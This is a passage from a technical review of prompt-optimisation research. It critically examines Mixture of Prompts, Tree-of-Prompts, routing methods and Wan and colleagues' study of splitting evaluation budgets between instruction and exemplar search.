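
*Sweeping Heterogeneity with Smart MoPs* (2023) also uses the name Mixture of Prompts, but it mixes "soft" prompts, which are vectors adjusted during training. A small network weights them using signals from inside the model. *ATTEMPT* (2022) and *Learning How to Ask* (2021) also mix soft prompts. None of these three methods can run through an API that accepts only text. *C-MOP* (2026) does write prompts in ordinary text, but it clusters examples to improve a single prompt.

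### An example with two clusters

Suppose that the task is to name the category that three items share. The embedding model places four labelled examples at these points (real vectors have far more than two dimensions):

| Labelled example | Vector |
|---|---|
| Python, Cobol, C → programming languages | (0, 0) |
| Gothic, Hittite, Sumerian → extinct languages | (0, 0.1) |
| France, Kenya, Peru → countries | (1, 0) |
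| Paris, Nairobi, Lima → capital cities | (1, 0.1) |

With one cluster, the total squared distance is 1.01, or 1.03 with the penalty. Including the penalty, two clusters give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, three give 0.065 and four give 0.08. Two clusters give the lowest total, so MoP makes one for languages and one for places.

For the languages prompt, the optimiser model writes two candidate instructions from the place examples. Combined with the language exemplars, they score as follows on 20 validation questions:

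| Candidate instruction | Language questions | Place questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the narrowest category that fits every item | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| Say what the items have in common | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 14 of 20 |

An ordinary search would choose the second instruction, but MoP chooses the first because the languages prompt will never be used for questions about places. If a new question, "Latin, Etruscan, Akkadian", is at (0.1, 0.06), MoP assigns it to the languages prompt.

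However, each prompt is chosen using fewer questions. With 50 validation questions and five equal clusters, each cluster gets ten, and the standard error of a 70% score rises from 6.5 to 14.5 points. MoP therefore needs more labelled data than a search for one prompt, and K-means can worsen the shortage by producing some very small clusters. Each cluster also gets fewer candidate instructions. Wang and colleagues allowed 20 in total in their experiments, so a task with ten clusters would have two for each.

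### The kernel-regression argument

Wang and colleagues justify the clustering with a theory of in-context learning from Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*. Kernel regression predicts an answer by averaging known answers, with more weight on those from similar cases:

ŷ(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the new question, xᵢ and yᵢ are the question and answer of exemplar i, and K measures how similar two questions are. If one exemplar has the answer 1 and a similarity of 0.9, and another has the answer 0 and a similarity of 0.1, the prediction is 0.9.

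If a language model works like this, distant exemplars barely affect its answer, so the prompt can leave them out. Wang and colleagues therefore look for clusters with little similarity to one another, and show that this leads to the K-means objective.

Han and colleagues prove their result for an idealised Bayesian predictor, assuming that its training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple statistical models of sequences), that the separators between exemplars clearly mark a new start, and that the predictor can tell different tasks apart. The approximation improves with more exemplars, but part of the error remains however many there are. They also tested the idea on GPT-J 6B with sentiment questions. They averaged the exemplars' labels using the attention weights of single components of the model, and the best of these averages matched the model's answers 89.2% of the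 time.

MoP adds further assumptions. It measures similarity with a separate embedding model, and questions that are similar under that model may not be similar under the target model. Its derivation of K-means from the goal of low similarity between clusters also treats one term as constant, which is correct if all clusters are the same size or if the vectors average to zero, but MoP guarantees neither. Finally, a weighted average doesn't depend on the order of the exemplars, but the output of a real model does. Both papers acknowledge this last gap.

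Even if the assumptions hold, the argument shows only that a cluster's exemplars can do nearly as well as the full set. It gives a reason to prefer similar exemplars when the full set does not fit in the prompt, but no reason to expect better answers than the full set would give. It also does not cover instructions, so fitting them to each cluster has to be justified by experiments.

### Results on 56 tasks

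Wang and colleagues tested MoP with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct on three collections of tasks: one of short language problems, one of code and mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard. They compared it with APE and with InstructZero, another instruction search. They ran each of these two methods without exemplars, with random exemplars, and with exemplars from the centres of clusters, for a total of six baselines. All methods could try 20 instructions, and all prompts with exemplars had the same number of them.

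MoP's average win rate against the six was 81%. On the 19 tasks in the paper's main results, it averaged 52.73%, compared with 41.39% for APE with random exemplars.

The complete results are much weaker. Across all 56 tasks in the paper's appendix (its introduction mentions 50), MoP's average gain over APE with random exemplars is 3.2 points. MoP gained an average of 11.3 points on the 19 tasks in the main results, but scored about one point lower than APE on the other 37. The 19 largest gains in the appendix average 11.9 points, so the tasks in the main results must be close to the most favourable selection possible.

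MoP's published win rate of 81% seems to include ties. Wang and colleagues advise treating gaps of less than one point as ties. By that rule, MoP beat APE with random exemplars on 24 tasks, tied on 19 and lost on 13. Counting only outright wins over all six competitors gives a rate well below 81%.

The largest gain, 29.7 points, came on the task of naming a shared category, where each prompt specialised in one or two subjects, such as celebrities. There was no gain on choosing the larger of two animals, because the task has no natural divisions and the clusters hardly differed. On film recommendation, MoP only equalled random exemplars, though Wang and colleagues present the task as a success because the clusters separated fantasy adventures from more serious films. Clusters that look sensible to a reader therefore do not always help the model.

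Retrieving similar exemplars for each question is a harder baseline for MoP to beat. MoP beat APE's instruction with retrieved exemplars on seven of ten BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which Wang and colleagues credit to its joint optimisation. Its average was only slightly higher, at 61.3% against 60.5%, because it lost by five and seven points on two of the other three tasks. MoP's practical advantage is that its exemplars are fixed, so a developer can inspect every prompt before using it.

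### How far the search is joint

Wang and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that instructions should fit the exemplars. On the shared-category task, they made four clusters and tested eight instructions with each cluster's exemplars. The ranking of the instructions changed considerably from one cluster to another. They also tested the four sets of exemplars without any instruction. For 83% of test questions, the model answered correctly with some sets and incorrectly with others.

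The choice of exemplars therefore matters on that task, but MoP gained more on it than on any other. Some of the changes in ranking may also be noise, since eight instructions with similar scores would change places on new questions even with the same exemplars.

The second kind of evidence is a comparison of four ways to choose the instructions. The table gives average scores over three runs, with standard deviations.

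| How MoP chose the instructions | Classifying maths problems | Picking out animals | Naming a shared category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: one instruction for all clusters | 94 ± 1.5 | 71 ± 6.3 | 52 ± 3.4 |
| Joint: one per cluster, scored on all validation questions | 93 ± 1.7 | 82 ± 9.0 | 56 ± 2.9 |
| Region-based, written from the cluster's own examples | 91 ± 1.4 | 72 ± 1.0 | 60 ± 4.9 |
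| Region-based, written from other clusters' examples (full MoP) | 95 ± 1.7 | 88 ± 6.9 | 59 ± 4.2 |

Fitting an instruction to each cluster clearly helped on the animals task, where full MoP beat the independent search by 17 points. Its 7-point lead on shared categories is uncertain with only three runs, and its 1-point lead on maths problems is within the noise. Full MoP's leads over joint search are within the noise on all three tasks, so the experiment does not show that scoring on each cluster's own questions helps. There is better evidence for writing instructions from other clusters' examples, which gained 4 and 16 points on two tasks and lost a negligible amount on the third.

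The standard deviations are unreliable. Full MoP appears in two places in the results with the same averages, but its standard deviation on shared categories is 4.2 in one and 0.4 in the other.

Grouping the exemplars by similarity contributed more than giving each cluster its own instruction. When Wang and colleagues assigned exemplars to clusters at random, the average over the three tasks fell from 80.7% to 66.3%. When they grouped exemplars by similarity but used one instruction for all clusters, it fell to 72.3%. These are three of the four tasks on which MoP gained most over APE with random exemplars, so both effects are probably smaller on other tasks.

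A more basic objection is that MoP never selects exemplars by their scores. It groups them with k-means, drops some at random, and never tests another subset or order. A mislabelled or confusing example can therefore stay in the prompt even if it does a lot of harm. The search is staged, although the paper calls it joint. MoP settles the exemplars first, then looks for an instruction that works well with them, and it cannot change the exemplars to suit a good instruction.

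*ClusterFewshot* (2026) suggests that scores would help. It uses validation scores to choose between a set of the individual top-scoring exemplars and a set of representatives from each cluster. This worked better overall than always using one kind of set, and the chosen fixed set consistently beat retrieving similar exemplars for each question. But the method builds one prompt for the whole task, so it does not show how much MoP would gain from selecting exemplars within each cluster.

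### Questions unlike the training data

A router based on similarity might fail when a new question resembles none of the clusters. To test this, Wang and colleagues used the embedding model to split each of the same three datasets into two dissimilar halves, then built the prompts from one half and tested them on the other.

| Method | Classifying maths problems | Picking out animals | Naming a shared category |
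|---|---|---|---|
| APE, no exemplars | 9 ± 11.0 | 62 ± 3.6 | 37 ± 4.1 |
| APE, random exemplars | 44 ± 6.6 | 61 ± 3.3 | 38 ± 0.4 |
| InstructZero, central exemplars | 48 ± 11.7 | 61 ± 1.4 | 44 ± 1.2 |
| MoP | 68 ± 4.7 | 60 ± 1.5 | 46 ± 1.8 |

On the animals task, MoP scored below all three other methods in the table, although Wang and colleagues write that it consistently outperformed other methods. Its two-point lead on shared categories could be chance, so its only clear win is on the maths problems. Wang and colleagues also suggest that even an unusual question benefits from going to the nearest cluster. That may be true of the maths problems, but MoP scored 13 to 28 points lower on the unusual questions than on ordinary test questions.

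Related work on choosing between whole models also suggests caution, because routing by cluster can work less well in unfamiliar domains. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) clusters questions, measures each model's errors in every cluster, and sends a new question to the model with the lowest error in that question's cluster, after allowing for cost. *Atlas* (2026) similarly uses clusters to choose combinations of models and tools. Its cluster-based router averaged 63.5% in familiar domains but 49.2% in unfamiliar ones, where a router trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) reached 59.4%.

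### Similar questions that need different prompts

Routing can also fail on familiar material, because questions that look alike may need different treatment. *Tree-of-Prompts* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked "What is 2+3?" and given a list of functions it can call. The model should call "add" if it is on the list, but if the list contains only "divide", the model should reply that no function is suitable. The two inputs are nearly identical, so an embedding model is likely to put them in the same cluster.

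Their method, Tree-of-Prompts, groups examples by the instructions they need:

1. For each training example, the optimiser model writes a prompt that would solve it.
2. The method embeds these prompts, instead of the questions, and uses K-means to split the examples into two groups.
3. In each group, the optimiser model revises the current prompt to correct its errors.
4. The method splits each group again and repeats the process until too few errors remain to learn from. The prompts at the ends of the branches form the final set.
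5. For a new question, a language model reads a description of the cases that each prompt handles well, and chooses one.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven tasks, which cover function calling, competition mathematics and five parts of BIG-Bench Hard. GPT-4o was the optimiser model.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| APE | 83.1 | 44.2 |
| MoP | 83.4 | 48.6 |
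| PromptAgent (one prompt, revised repeatedly) | 85.2 | 48.5 |
| PromptAgent run separately in each MoP cluster | 83.8 | 50.1 |
| Tree-of-Prompts | 86.6 | 53.1 |

With GPT-4o mini, one carefully revised prompt beat MoP. Running the same revision process separately in each cluster made the result worse, probably because each revision drew on fewer errors and on no lessons from the other clusters. Tree-of-Prompts reduces this problem by starting each new prompt from its parent, so rules for the whole task carry over to every branch.

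MoP did better than PromptAgent on the rarer questions, where no function was suitable, scoring 81.4% against 78.4%. It did worse by a larger margin on the common, answerable questions, scoring 84.3% against 89.1%.

Kim and colleagues' comparison may underrate MoP. They describe it as writing each cluster's instructions from that cluster's own examples, but that variant did worse than the full method on two of the three tasks in Wang and colleagues' test. If Kim and colleagues ran that variant, the full method might have scored higher.

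Kim and colleagues estimated how much accuracy routing loses by counting a question as correct if any of the final prompts answered it correctly. On the mathematics questions with GPT-4o mini, this raised MoP's score from 62.4% to 75.9% and Tree-of-Prompts' from 65.1% to 78.5%. No real router could recover the whole difference, because with several attempts at each question, some of the correct answers will be lucky guesses. On a set of yes-or-no questions about causes, the same count raised Tree-of-Prompts' score from 74% to 94%, but four random guesses would also include the right answer 94% of the time.

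### Other ways to choose a prompt

In *Automatic Prompt Selection for Large Language Models*, Do, Hoang and colleagues (2024) replace the nearest-cluster rule with a small trained model. They group training questions into ten clusters and have GPT-3.5 Turbo write three instructions for each cluster. They then collect 3,000 answers produced with these instructions and train a model with 125 million parameters to predict which instruction will work on which question. Preparing the instructions and training data cost $5 to $10.

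On GSM8K, accuracy was 78.5% with the best single instruction and 79.1% with an instruction chosen for each question. Taking a vote among the top five instructions raised accuracy to 81.5% but required five calls per question. On AQuA, a harder set of algebra problems, choosing an instruction for each question raised accuracy from 59.5% to 63.8%. This gain is larger but less certain, because the test has only 254 questions. Do and colleagues did not compare the trained model with a nearest-cluster rule, so it is unclear whether the extra training is worthwhile.

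Another option is to use several clusters at once. *CDW-CoT* (2025) learns which reasoning demonstrations work best in each cluster, then weights the clusters by their distance from the new question.

*ConstitutionalExperts* (Petridis, Wedin and colleagues, 2024) applies routing to instructions without exemplars. It divides the training data into two or three clusters and learns a list of principles for each. The optimiser model explains a wrong answer, then adds, edits or deletes one principle at a time, so a reader can follow each change. In a task on offensive conversations, one list specialised in sexually explicit messages and the other in sarcasm and insults.

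They also added the same clustering and routing to ProTeGi and PromptBreeder, so the experiment is a useful test of routing itself. The table summarises F1 scores on six classification datasets, with a version of PaLM 2 as the target model.

| Optimiser | Average F1, one prompt | Average F1, routed prompts | Datasets improved | Datasets made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConstitutionalExperts | 0.733 | 0.748 | 5 | 0 |
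| ProTeGi | 0.667 | 0.703 | 3 | 2 |
| PromptBreeder | 0.498 | 0.495 | 3 | 2 |

Petridis and colleagues report that routing improved all three optimisers, with an average gain of 2.9% for PromptBreeder. That figure averages relative changes, so a rise from 0.12 to 0.15 on one dataset counts as a 25% improvement. In absolute terms, PromptBreeder's average score fell slightly. ProTeGi's gain came almost entirely from two datasets. Routing produced small, fairly consistent gains for the method designed for it and mixed results for the other two.

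Some methods go further and adapt the prompt to each question. *P3* (2025), for example, optimises a general system prompt in advance, then adjusts the user's own prompt as it arrives. *Knowing How to Edit* (2025) warns that many such methods rely on noisy feedback from a language model, while others need a separate reward model or access to the target model's internal states. Prompts written as each question arrives also skip the validation step. In tests by Kim and colleagues on the five BIG-Bench Hard tasks, three methods that write a new prompt for each question averaged 64% to 76%, below the 78.5% of a fixed prompt written by a person. Do and colleagues found a larger loss on GSM8K, where asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a prompt for each problem reduced accuracy from 74.6% with no instruction to 58.8%.

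## Whether searching both parts pays at equal cost

Most of the comparisons so far change several things at once. GEPA and MIPROv2, for example, differ in whether they search exemplars, how they write instructions, and what information they use. Wan and colleagues (2024) separated instructions from exemplars by pairing each of five instruction methods with each of six exemplar methods and counting the prompt evaluations each pair used.

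### The design

All five instruction conditions start from "Let's think step by step". One leaves it alone, and the others try to improve it with APE, ProTeGi, PromptAgent or OPRO. Each of these searches gets 32 prompt evaluations and runs without exemplars. The experimenters then fixed the winning instruction and tried six ways of adding exemplars:

1. Add none.
2. Add three at random.
3. Add the three whose questions are nearest to the current query, according to an embedding model.
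4. Add three diverse ones, each from the centre of a different cluster.
5. Run a random search, which scores 32 random sets of three and keeps the best.
6. Run a mutation search, which scores eight random sets, makes eight variants of the best set by swapping one exemplar in each, and repeats until it has used 32 evaluations.

Only the two searches use validation scores to choose exemplars, so only they require prompt evaluations for that choice. All the exemplars are self-generated, with the target model's own answers and any reasoning it wrote. An instruction search already produces these answers when it scores its candidates, so the exemplars need no extra labels.

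Wan and colleagues' main target models were PaLM 2 (text-bison-002), Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, each with a stronger Google model as the optimiser. They also ran a smaller test with GPT-3.5. Their benchmarks were MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 26 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, with a fifth of each task's questions used for validation.

### The main results

The table gives average test accuracy in percent for PaLM 2 on BIG-Bench Hard.

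| Instruction | No exemplars | Random | Nearest | Diverse | Random search | Mutation search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 60.30 | 66.91 | 66.09 | 66.74 | 71.16 | 72.92 |
| APE | 64.96 | 69.11 | 69.01 | 70.81 | 75.88 | 76.25 |
| ProTeGi | 68.13 | 70.81 | 70.01 | 69.25 | 75.90 | 77.29 |
| PromptAgent | 65.66 | 67.65 | 67.82 | 67.35 | 72.51 | 72.77 |
| OPRO | 63.04 | 68.50 | 68.33 | 67.57 | 73.02 | 73.06 |

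The tasks have about 5,000 test questions in total, so each average has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, not including random variation between searches.

Optimising only the instruction raised accuracy from 60.30% to 68.13% at best, and optimising only the exemplars raised it to 72.92%. Optimising both gave the highest accuracy, 77.29%, but used 64 evaluations, twice as many as either search alone.

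The 4.8-point gap between the two single searches somewhat overstates the advantage of searching for exemplars. An instruction search already produces correct answers that can be reused as exemplars, and adding three of them at random requires no evaluations. With these, ProTeGi scored 70.81%, which reduces the mutation search's lead to 2.1 points and random search's lead to 0.4.

In the same comparison on other models, searched exemplars with the unoptimised instruction beat the best searched instruction with unsearched exemplars by 3.1 points on Gemini 1.0 and 4.6 on GPT-3.5. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, APE with the nearest exemplars scored 83.71%, slightly above the 83.25% for exemplar search alone. The finding that exemplars matter more than instructions therefore holds clearly for the older models but not for the newest one in the study.

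Wan and colleagues attribute the strength of exemplars to imitation. In one task, the model must work out from a chain of statements who is telling the truth. PaLM 2 scored 55% with the starting instruction, 82% with the best instruction and 97% with the best exemplars. The best instruction described a procedure in words, but it wrongly told the model to stop on finding a liar and conclude that the previous speaker lied too. The exemplars used a simple pattern, such as "Ryan says Audrie lies. So Ryan lies", which the model copied line by line.

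Exemplars can also override an instruction. On a sarcasm-recognition task, where written reasoning is known to be unhelpful, the winning exemplars gave only the answer. PaLM 2 then answered directly too, despite an instruction to work step by step, and accuracy rose from 73% to 87%.

An instruction that does well without exemplars may do badly with them. PromptAgent's instructions ranked second of the five conditions when the prompt had no exemplars, but last when it had exemplars chosen by search. The bottom three conditions were nearly tied in that second setting, but PromptAgent had still lost its five-point lead over the unoptimised instruction.

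### Do the gains add up?

For PaLM 2, optimising both parts gained less than the two separate gains added together, so it was not literally "greater than the sum of its parts", as Wan and colleagues write. Optimising instructions alone gained 7.83 points and optimising exemplars alone gained 12.62. Added to the starting score of 60.30%, these gains would give 80.75%, but optimising both gave 77.29%, so the gains overlap by about 3.5 points.

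The next table repeats the calculation for the other models and for MMLU. ProTeGi is the instruction method throughout. The exemplar method is mutation search in the first three rows and random search in the others.

| Target model and benchmark | Neither part | Instruction gain | Exemplar gain | Sum predicts | Both parts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, BIG-Bench Hard | 60.30 | 7.83 | 12.62 | 80.75 | 77.29 | −3.46 |
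| Gemini 1.0 Pro, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.14 | 2.77 | 12.63 | 78.54 | 79.01 | +0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, BIG-Bench Hard | 75.07 | 5.32 | 7.35 | 87.74 | 84.49 | −3.25 |
| GPT-3.5, 11 of the same tasks | 58.99 | 9.91 | 17.80 | 86.70 | 80.17 | −6.53 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 65.77 | 3.96 | 6.98 | 76.71 | 72.31 | −4.40 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, MMLU | 69.06 | −0.43 | 2.32 | 70.95 | 71.19 | +0.24 |

The sum is too high in four rows and about right in the other two. On MMLU, optimising the instruction no longer helped once the exemplars were good. It lowered accuracy by 0.44 points with PaLM 2 and 0.19 with Gemini 1.0, differences small enough to be due to chance.

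Part of the overlap is a ceiling effect. On four of PaLM 2's tasks, the two gains add up to a score above 100%, which no prompt could reach (120% on the truth-telling task, for example). Capping these four predictions at 100% lowers the predicted average to 78.35%, only about one point above the measured score.

The results also vary widely around the average. In the same PaLM 2 experiment, optimising both parts gained less than the sum of the separate gains on 18 tasks and more on eight. On multi-step arithmetic, accuracy was 38.0% with neither part optimised, 43.0% with the instruction, 51.5% with the exemplars and 82.5% with both, whereas adding the separate gains predicts 56.5%. On a task that tracks seven objects as people swap them, optimising both gave 81.5%, against a prediction of 58.5%. The choice of test questions can't explain differences of 26 and 23 points. Instructions and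 exemplars therefore reinforce each other on some tasks, but mostly they correct the same mistakes.

### Splitting one budget

Wan and colleagues give evidence for a different claim, that with a fixed number of evaluations, dividing them between instructions and exemplars beats using them all on one. They gave each search 32 evaluations, and the divided search used the first few on the instruction and the rest on exemplars. The column headings below give the number of evaluations used on instructions and then on exemplars. The last column is the exception, with 64 evaluations in total.

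| Target model and instruction method | 32 + 0 | 24 + 8 | 16 + 16 | 8 + 24 | 0 + 32 | 32 + 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, APE | 70.81 | 73.26 | 74.49 | 76.14 | 72.92 | 76.25 |
| PaLM 2, ProTeGi | 70.81 | not run | 73.98 | 76.41 | 72.92 | 77.29 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, ProTeGi | 72.72 | not run | 78.64 | 77.36 | 75.77 | 79.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, APE | 83.25 | 84.90 | 85.17 | 84.82 | 83.71 | 85.04 |

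Every split of the evaluations between instructions and exemplars beat searching either one alone. With PaLM 2 and APE, spending eight evaluations on instructions and 24 on exemplars reached 76.14%, which is 3.2 points better than searching exemplars alone and practically equal to the search that used twice as many evaluations.

The instruction-only column is a strong baseline because its prompts already contain exemplars that required no evaluations. The APE score of 70.81%, for example, is for a prompt with three diverse exemplars, and would be 64.96% without them. The two single-search scores for Gemini 1.5 seem to be swapped in the paper, since its main results give 83.25% for exemplar search and 83.71% for APE with the nearest exemplars. The mixed splits score higher than both, so the conclusion holds either way.

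The best split varied, and a developer would not know it in advance, so choosing it from the test scores overstates the benefit. But a fixed split of eight and 24 would have beaten the better single search in all four rows, by 1.1 to 3.5 points, and an even split would have beaten it by 1.1 to 2.9 points.

Diminishing returns explain much of this. PaLM 2 scored 66.91% with three random exemplars and the unoptimised instruction. A mutation search raised this to 71.48% with 16 evaluations and 72.92% with 32, so the second half of the budget added only 1.4 points. Random search scored 71.34% with 16 evaluations and 71.16% with 32, so the second half added nothing. Moving eight evaluations away from exemplars therefore lowers the score only slightly.

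Those eight evaluations can improve the instruction a lot. They are enough for one generation of APE, which at this stage chooses among simple variations on "Let's think step by step". A better instruction also produces a better pool of exemplars, because the exemplars come from the target model's answers under the chosen instruction.

For example, one question in the arithmetic task was (−4 + 5 − 4 − −6) × (−3 × −1 × 2 − −4), which equals 3 × 10 = 30. With an optimised instruction and no exemplars, PaLM 2 worked in clear steps but got 5 for the first bracket and answered 50. With searched exemplars and the starting instruction, it imitated the exemplars' terse strings of symbols and answered −6. One of those exemplars had garbled working but the right final number. With both parts optimised, the exemplars showed labelled steps in full sentences, and PaLM 2 answered 30. Over the whole task,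 it scored 62.5% with only the instruction optimised, 51.5% with only the exemplars optimised and 75.0% with both.

"Equal cost" here means an equal number of prompt evaluations, but longer prompts use more tokens per evaluation. Suppose that an instruction and question take 150 tokens together, each exemplar takes 200, and the validation set has 50 questions. Then 32 evaluations without exemplars use 240,000 input tokens, and 32 with three exemplars use 1.2 million. Splitting them into eight without exemplars and 24 with three uses 960,000, which is less than searching only exemplars but four times as much as searching only instructions. Counting evaluations also leaves out calls to the optimiser model, which an exemplar search does not need.

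### Staged against interleaved search

These experiments use a staged search that doesn't revise the instruction after choosing exemplars, so in principle it can miss an instruction and exemplars that work well together. Wan and colleagues tested two alternatives in an appendix.

In the first test, they reversed the order by choosing exemplars under the starting instruction and then optimising the instruction with those exemplars fixed. The test covered 11 tasks, and all searches used APE, random search and a total of 32 evaluations.

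| Target model | Instruction only | Exemplars only | Instruction first | Exemplars first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 68.98 | 78.18 | 78.47 | 79.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.20 | 85.75 | 87.82 | 86.97 |

Neither order is consistently better. On Gemini 1.0, optimising exemplars first scored 1.2 points higher than optimising the instruction first, but it led by 17 points on a task about recognising geometric shapes, and without that task it would be slightly behind. The table also contains the weakest evidence for splitting the budget, since instruction first beat optimising exemplars alone by only 0.3 points on the same model.

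The second alternative alternates between the parts and comes closer to a true joint search. Each generation of this interleaved search has four steps:

1. Score a group of instructions, each combined with the best exemplars found so far.
2. Keep the top instructions and ask the optimiser model to rephrase them for the next generation.
3. Make new exemplar sets by swapping one exemplar in the best set for another correct answer, taken from the answers under the best instruction so far.
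4. Score these sets with that instruction, and keep the best.

With PaLM 2 on all 26 tasks, the interleaved search scored 74.6%. The staged search scored 74.5% when it divided its budget equally and 76.1% with the split of eight and 24. At this budget, optimising both parts was worthwhile, but alternating between them was not. A search of 32 evaluations has few chances to use results from one part to improve the other, so a longer search might benefit more from alternating.

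Wan and colleagues compared their staged search with PromptBreeder, which evolves the instruction and exemplars together. They ran PromptBreeder with 40 units for ten generations, which took 240 evaluations. The staged search used 100 evaluations, 25 on the instruction and 75 on the exemplars. The table gives PaLM 2's test accuracy in percent on four tasks.

| Task | Staged search | PromptBreeder |
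|---|---|---|
| Film recommendation | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 79.0 | 74.5 |
| Counting objects | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| Humorous edits of names | 82.0 | 87.0 |
| Average | 87.5 | 87.1 |

The averages are effectively equal, so the staged search saved more than half of the evaluations without losing accuracy. Wan and colleagues take this as further evidence that searching exemplars matters more than elaborate changes to instructions. They also quote PromptBreeder's developers, who admit that when exemplars evolve too, "the task-prompts drift into nonsense" because the exemplars largely determine the score. However, the two methods differ in many other ways, and four tasks are too few to show which difference matters.

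### What survives from validation to test

A search optimises the validation score, and some of that score comes from luck or overfitting. Wan and colleagues measured how much accuracy each kind of optimised prompt lost between validation and test. The drop ranged from slightly below zero to about 13 points, and was smaller for exemplars than for instructions in all five combinations of model and benchmark studied.

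The difference mattered most on MMLU, where the validation sets are much smaller. Optimised instructions matched or beat optimised exemplars on the validation questions there, but the advantage did not carry over to the test, so a developer who had only the validation scores would have chosen the wrong method.

The result for exemplars is more impressive because these prompts sometimes contain the answer to a question used to score them, which should widen the gap.

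The gap is probably smaller partly because an exemplar search has fewer ways to fit the validation set. It can only choose from existing correct answers, but ProTeGi's optimiser model is given the validation errors and can write a rule for each one, including rules that help only on those questions.

Wan and colleagues also reduced the validation set to as little as 2% of each task's data, about five questions. ProTeGi's instructions then did no better than the starting instruction, and the combination of ProTeGi and exemplar search, the best method with plenty of data, lost much of its accuracy. Exemplar search with the starting instruction lost the least accuracy. Five questions give at most ten sets of three exemplars, ignoring order, so the search can hardly overfit. The advice to divide the budget therefore applies only with at least a few dozen labelled questions, and searching exemplars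 alone is safer with only five or ten.

These results may be specific to the instruction methods of 2023, since Agrawal and colleagues found the opposite ranking with GEPA in 2025.

### Three chosen exemplars against all of them

A model that accepts very long prompts could make exemplar search unnecessary, because a developer could include every correct answer. Wan and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose prompts had room for every validation question it had answered correctly, up to about 50 per task.

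| Instruction | All correct answers | Three from random search | Three from mutation search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 80.43 | 83.25 | 82.42 |
| APE | 81.20 | 85.04 | 84.76 |
| ProTeGi | 83.52 | 84.47 | 84.49 |

With every instruction, three searched exemplars did better on average than all the exemplars together, and they make each query far cheaper. But much of the lead in the first two rows comes from the truth-telling task. With the unoptimised instruction, accuracy on that task was 93% without exemplars, 100% with three searched ones and 52%, about chance, with all of them. Leaving that task out shrinks random search's lead from 2.8 points to 1.0 with the unoptimised instruction, and from 3.8 to 2.2 with APE. Using every exemplar was usually almost as good, but it occasionally failed badly, and a validation score would have revealed those failures.

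Adding more random exemplars did not match searching for them either. With PaLM 2 and the unoptimised instruction, accuracy was 66.9% with three random exemplars, 67.8% with ten and 66.9% with 20, all well below the 72.9% for three searched exemplars. Gemini 1.0 Pro peaked at 71.9% with ten random exemplars and fell to 69.2% with 20, compared with 75.8% for three searched ones. EASE's best prompts did contain dozens of exemplars, but EASE searched for which ones to include, and the tasks had unfamiliar rules.

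### Examples hidden in instructions

Instruction and exemplar methods overlap more than the grid shows, because optimiser models sometimes put examples into the instructions they write. The clearest case is ProTeGi's best prompt for adjective ordering, which includes four questions copied from the validation set.

On this task, PaLM 2 scored 55.5% with the starting instruction, 71.0% with only the wording of ProTeGi's prompt, 80.5% with only the copied examples and 84.5% with both. The wording, which lists types of adjective in order and adds a mnemonic, raised the score by 15.5 points on its own, and the examples alone raised it by 25. Searching for exemplars explicitly could do at least as well, since the starting instruction scored 89.0% with exemplars from the mutation search. Adding such exemplars to ProTeGi's instruction left its score at 84.5%, as one might expect if the examples already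 copied into it provided the same benefit.

Wan and colleagues found similar text in other high-scoring prompts. One "instruction" for multi-step arithmetic was only a worked solution to the equation 2(x + 3) − 5 = 15. It scored 74.5%, compared with 38.0% for the starting instruction, although the task contains no equations to solve. The solution may have helped by showing orderly steps, as the exemplars in the earlier arithmetic case did.

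They conclude that hidden examples are common in the best instructions and often contribute more than the rest of the text. The evidence for "often" is thin, because they separated the examples from the wording in only two prompts, and only one supported the claim. In the other, which was for counting objects, the full text scored 84.0%, the wording without the example 80.0% and the example alone 72.5%. In other cases, they could not run the test because removing the examples left no ordinary instruction.

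If hidden examples are widespread, the grid overstates how much wording contributes, because some of the gain attributed to instructions comes from exemplars. This would also help explain why the two gains overlap.

Later optimisers differ on this point. *PRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompts, and examples appeared in those prompts during training without being specifically encouraged. Some of the examples were invented rather than copied from the training data. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA's prompts instead often contain detailed rules and explanations. This makes GEPA's gains harder to attribute to hidden examples, although the evidence is the content of the prompts, not tests that remove parts of them.

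### Limits of the study

The budget of 32 evaluations suits some methods better than others. OPRO normally runs for 200 steps but ran for only four here. The results show which part to search when evaluations are scarce, but an instruction search with fifty times the budget might close the gap.

Wan and colleagues tried to treat the instruction methods fairly by starting APE from "Let's think step by step". APE usually starts from instructions inferred from examples, but with PaLM 2 these averaged only 56.7%, less than "Let's think step by step", because the model often skipped its reasoning.

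The scoring program took the text between fixed markers as the answer. Exemplars show where the markers go, so part of their advantage may come from teaching the output format. The instruction conditions included a sentence explaining the markers, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

All the tasks also have short answers that a program can check. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test long, open-ended writing or measures of safety. Their tables give one score per combination and don't show how much it would vary across repeated searches, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence.

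### Evidence from newer models

In slides for their 2024 conference presentation, Wan and colleagues state that Google's commercial Vertex AI Prompt Optimizer also optimises instructions and exemplars jointly. The promptolution library lets developers run an instruction-only optimiser such as OPRO and then add exemplars by random selection or random search. Zehle and colleagues justify this option by citing Wan and colleagues' 2024 results.

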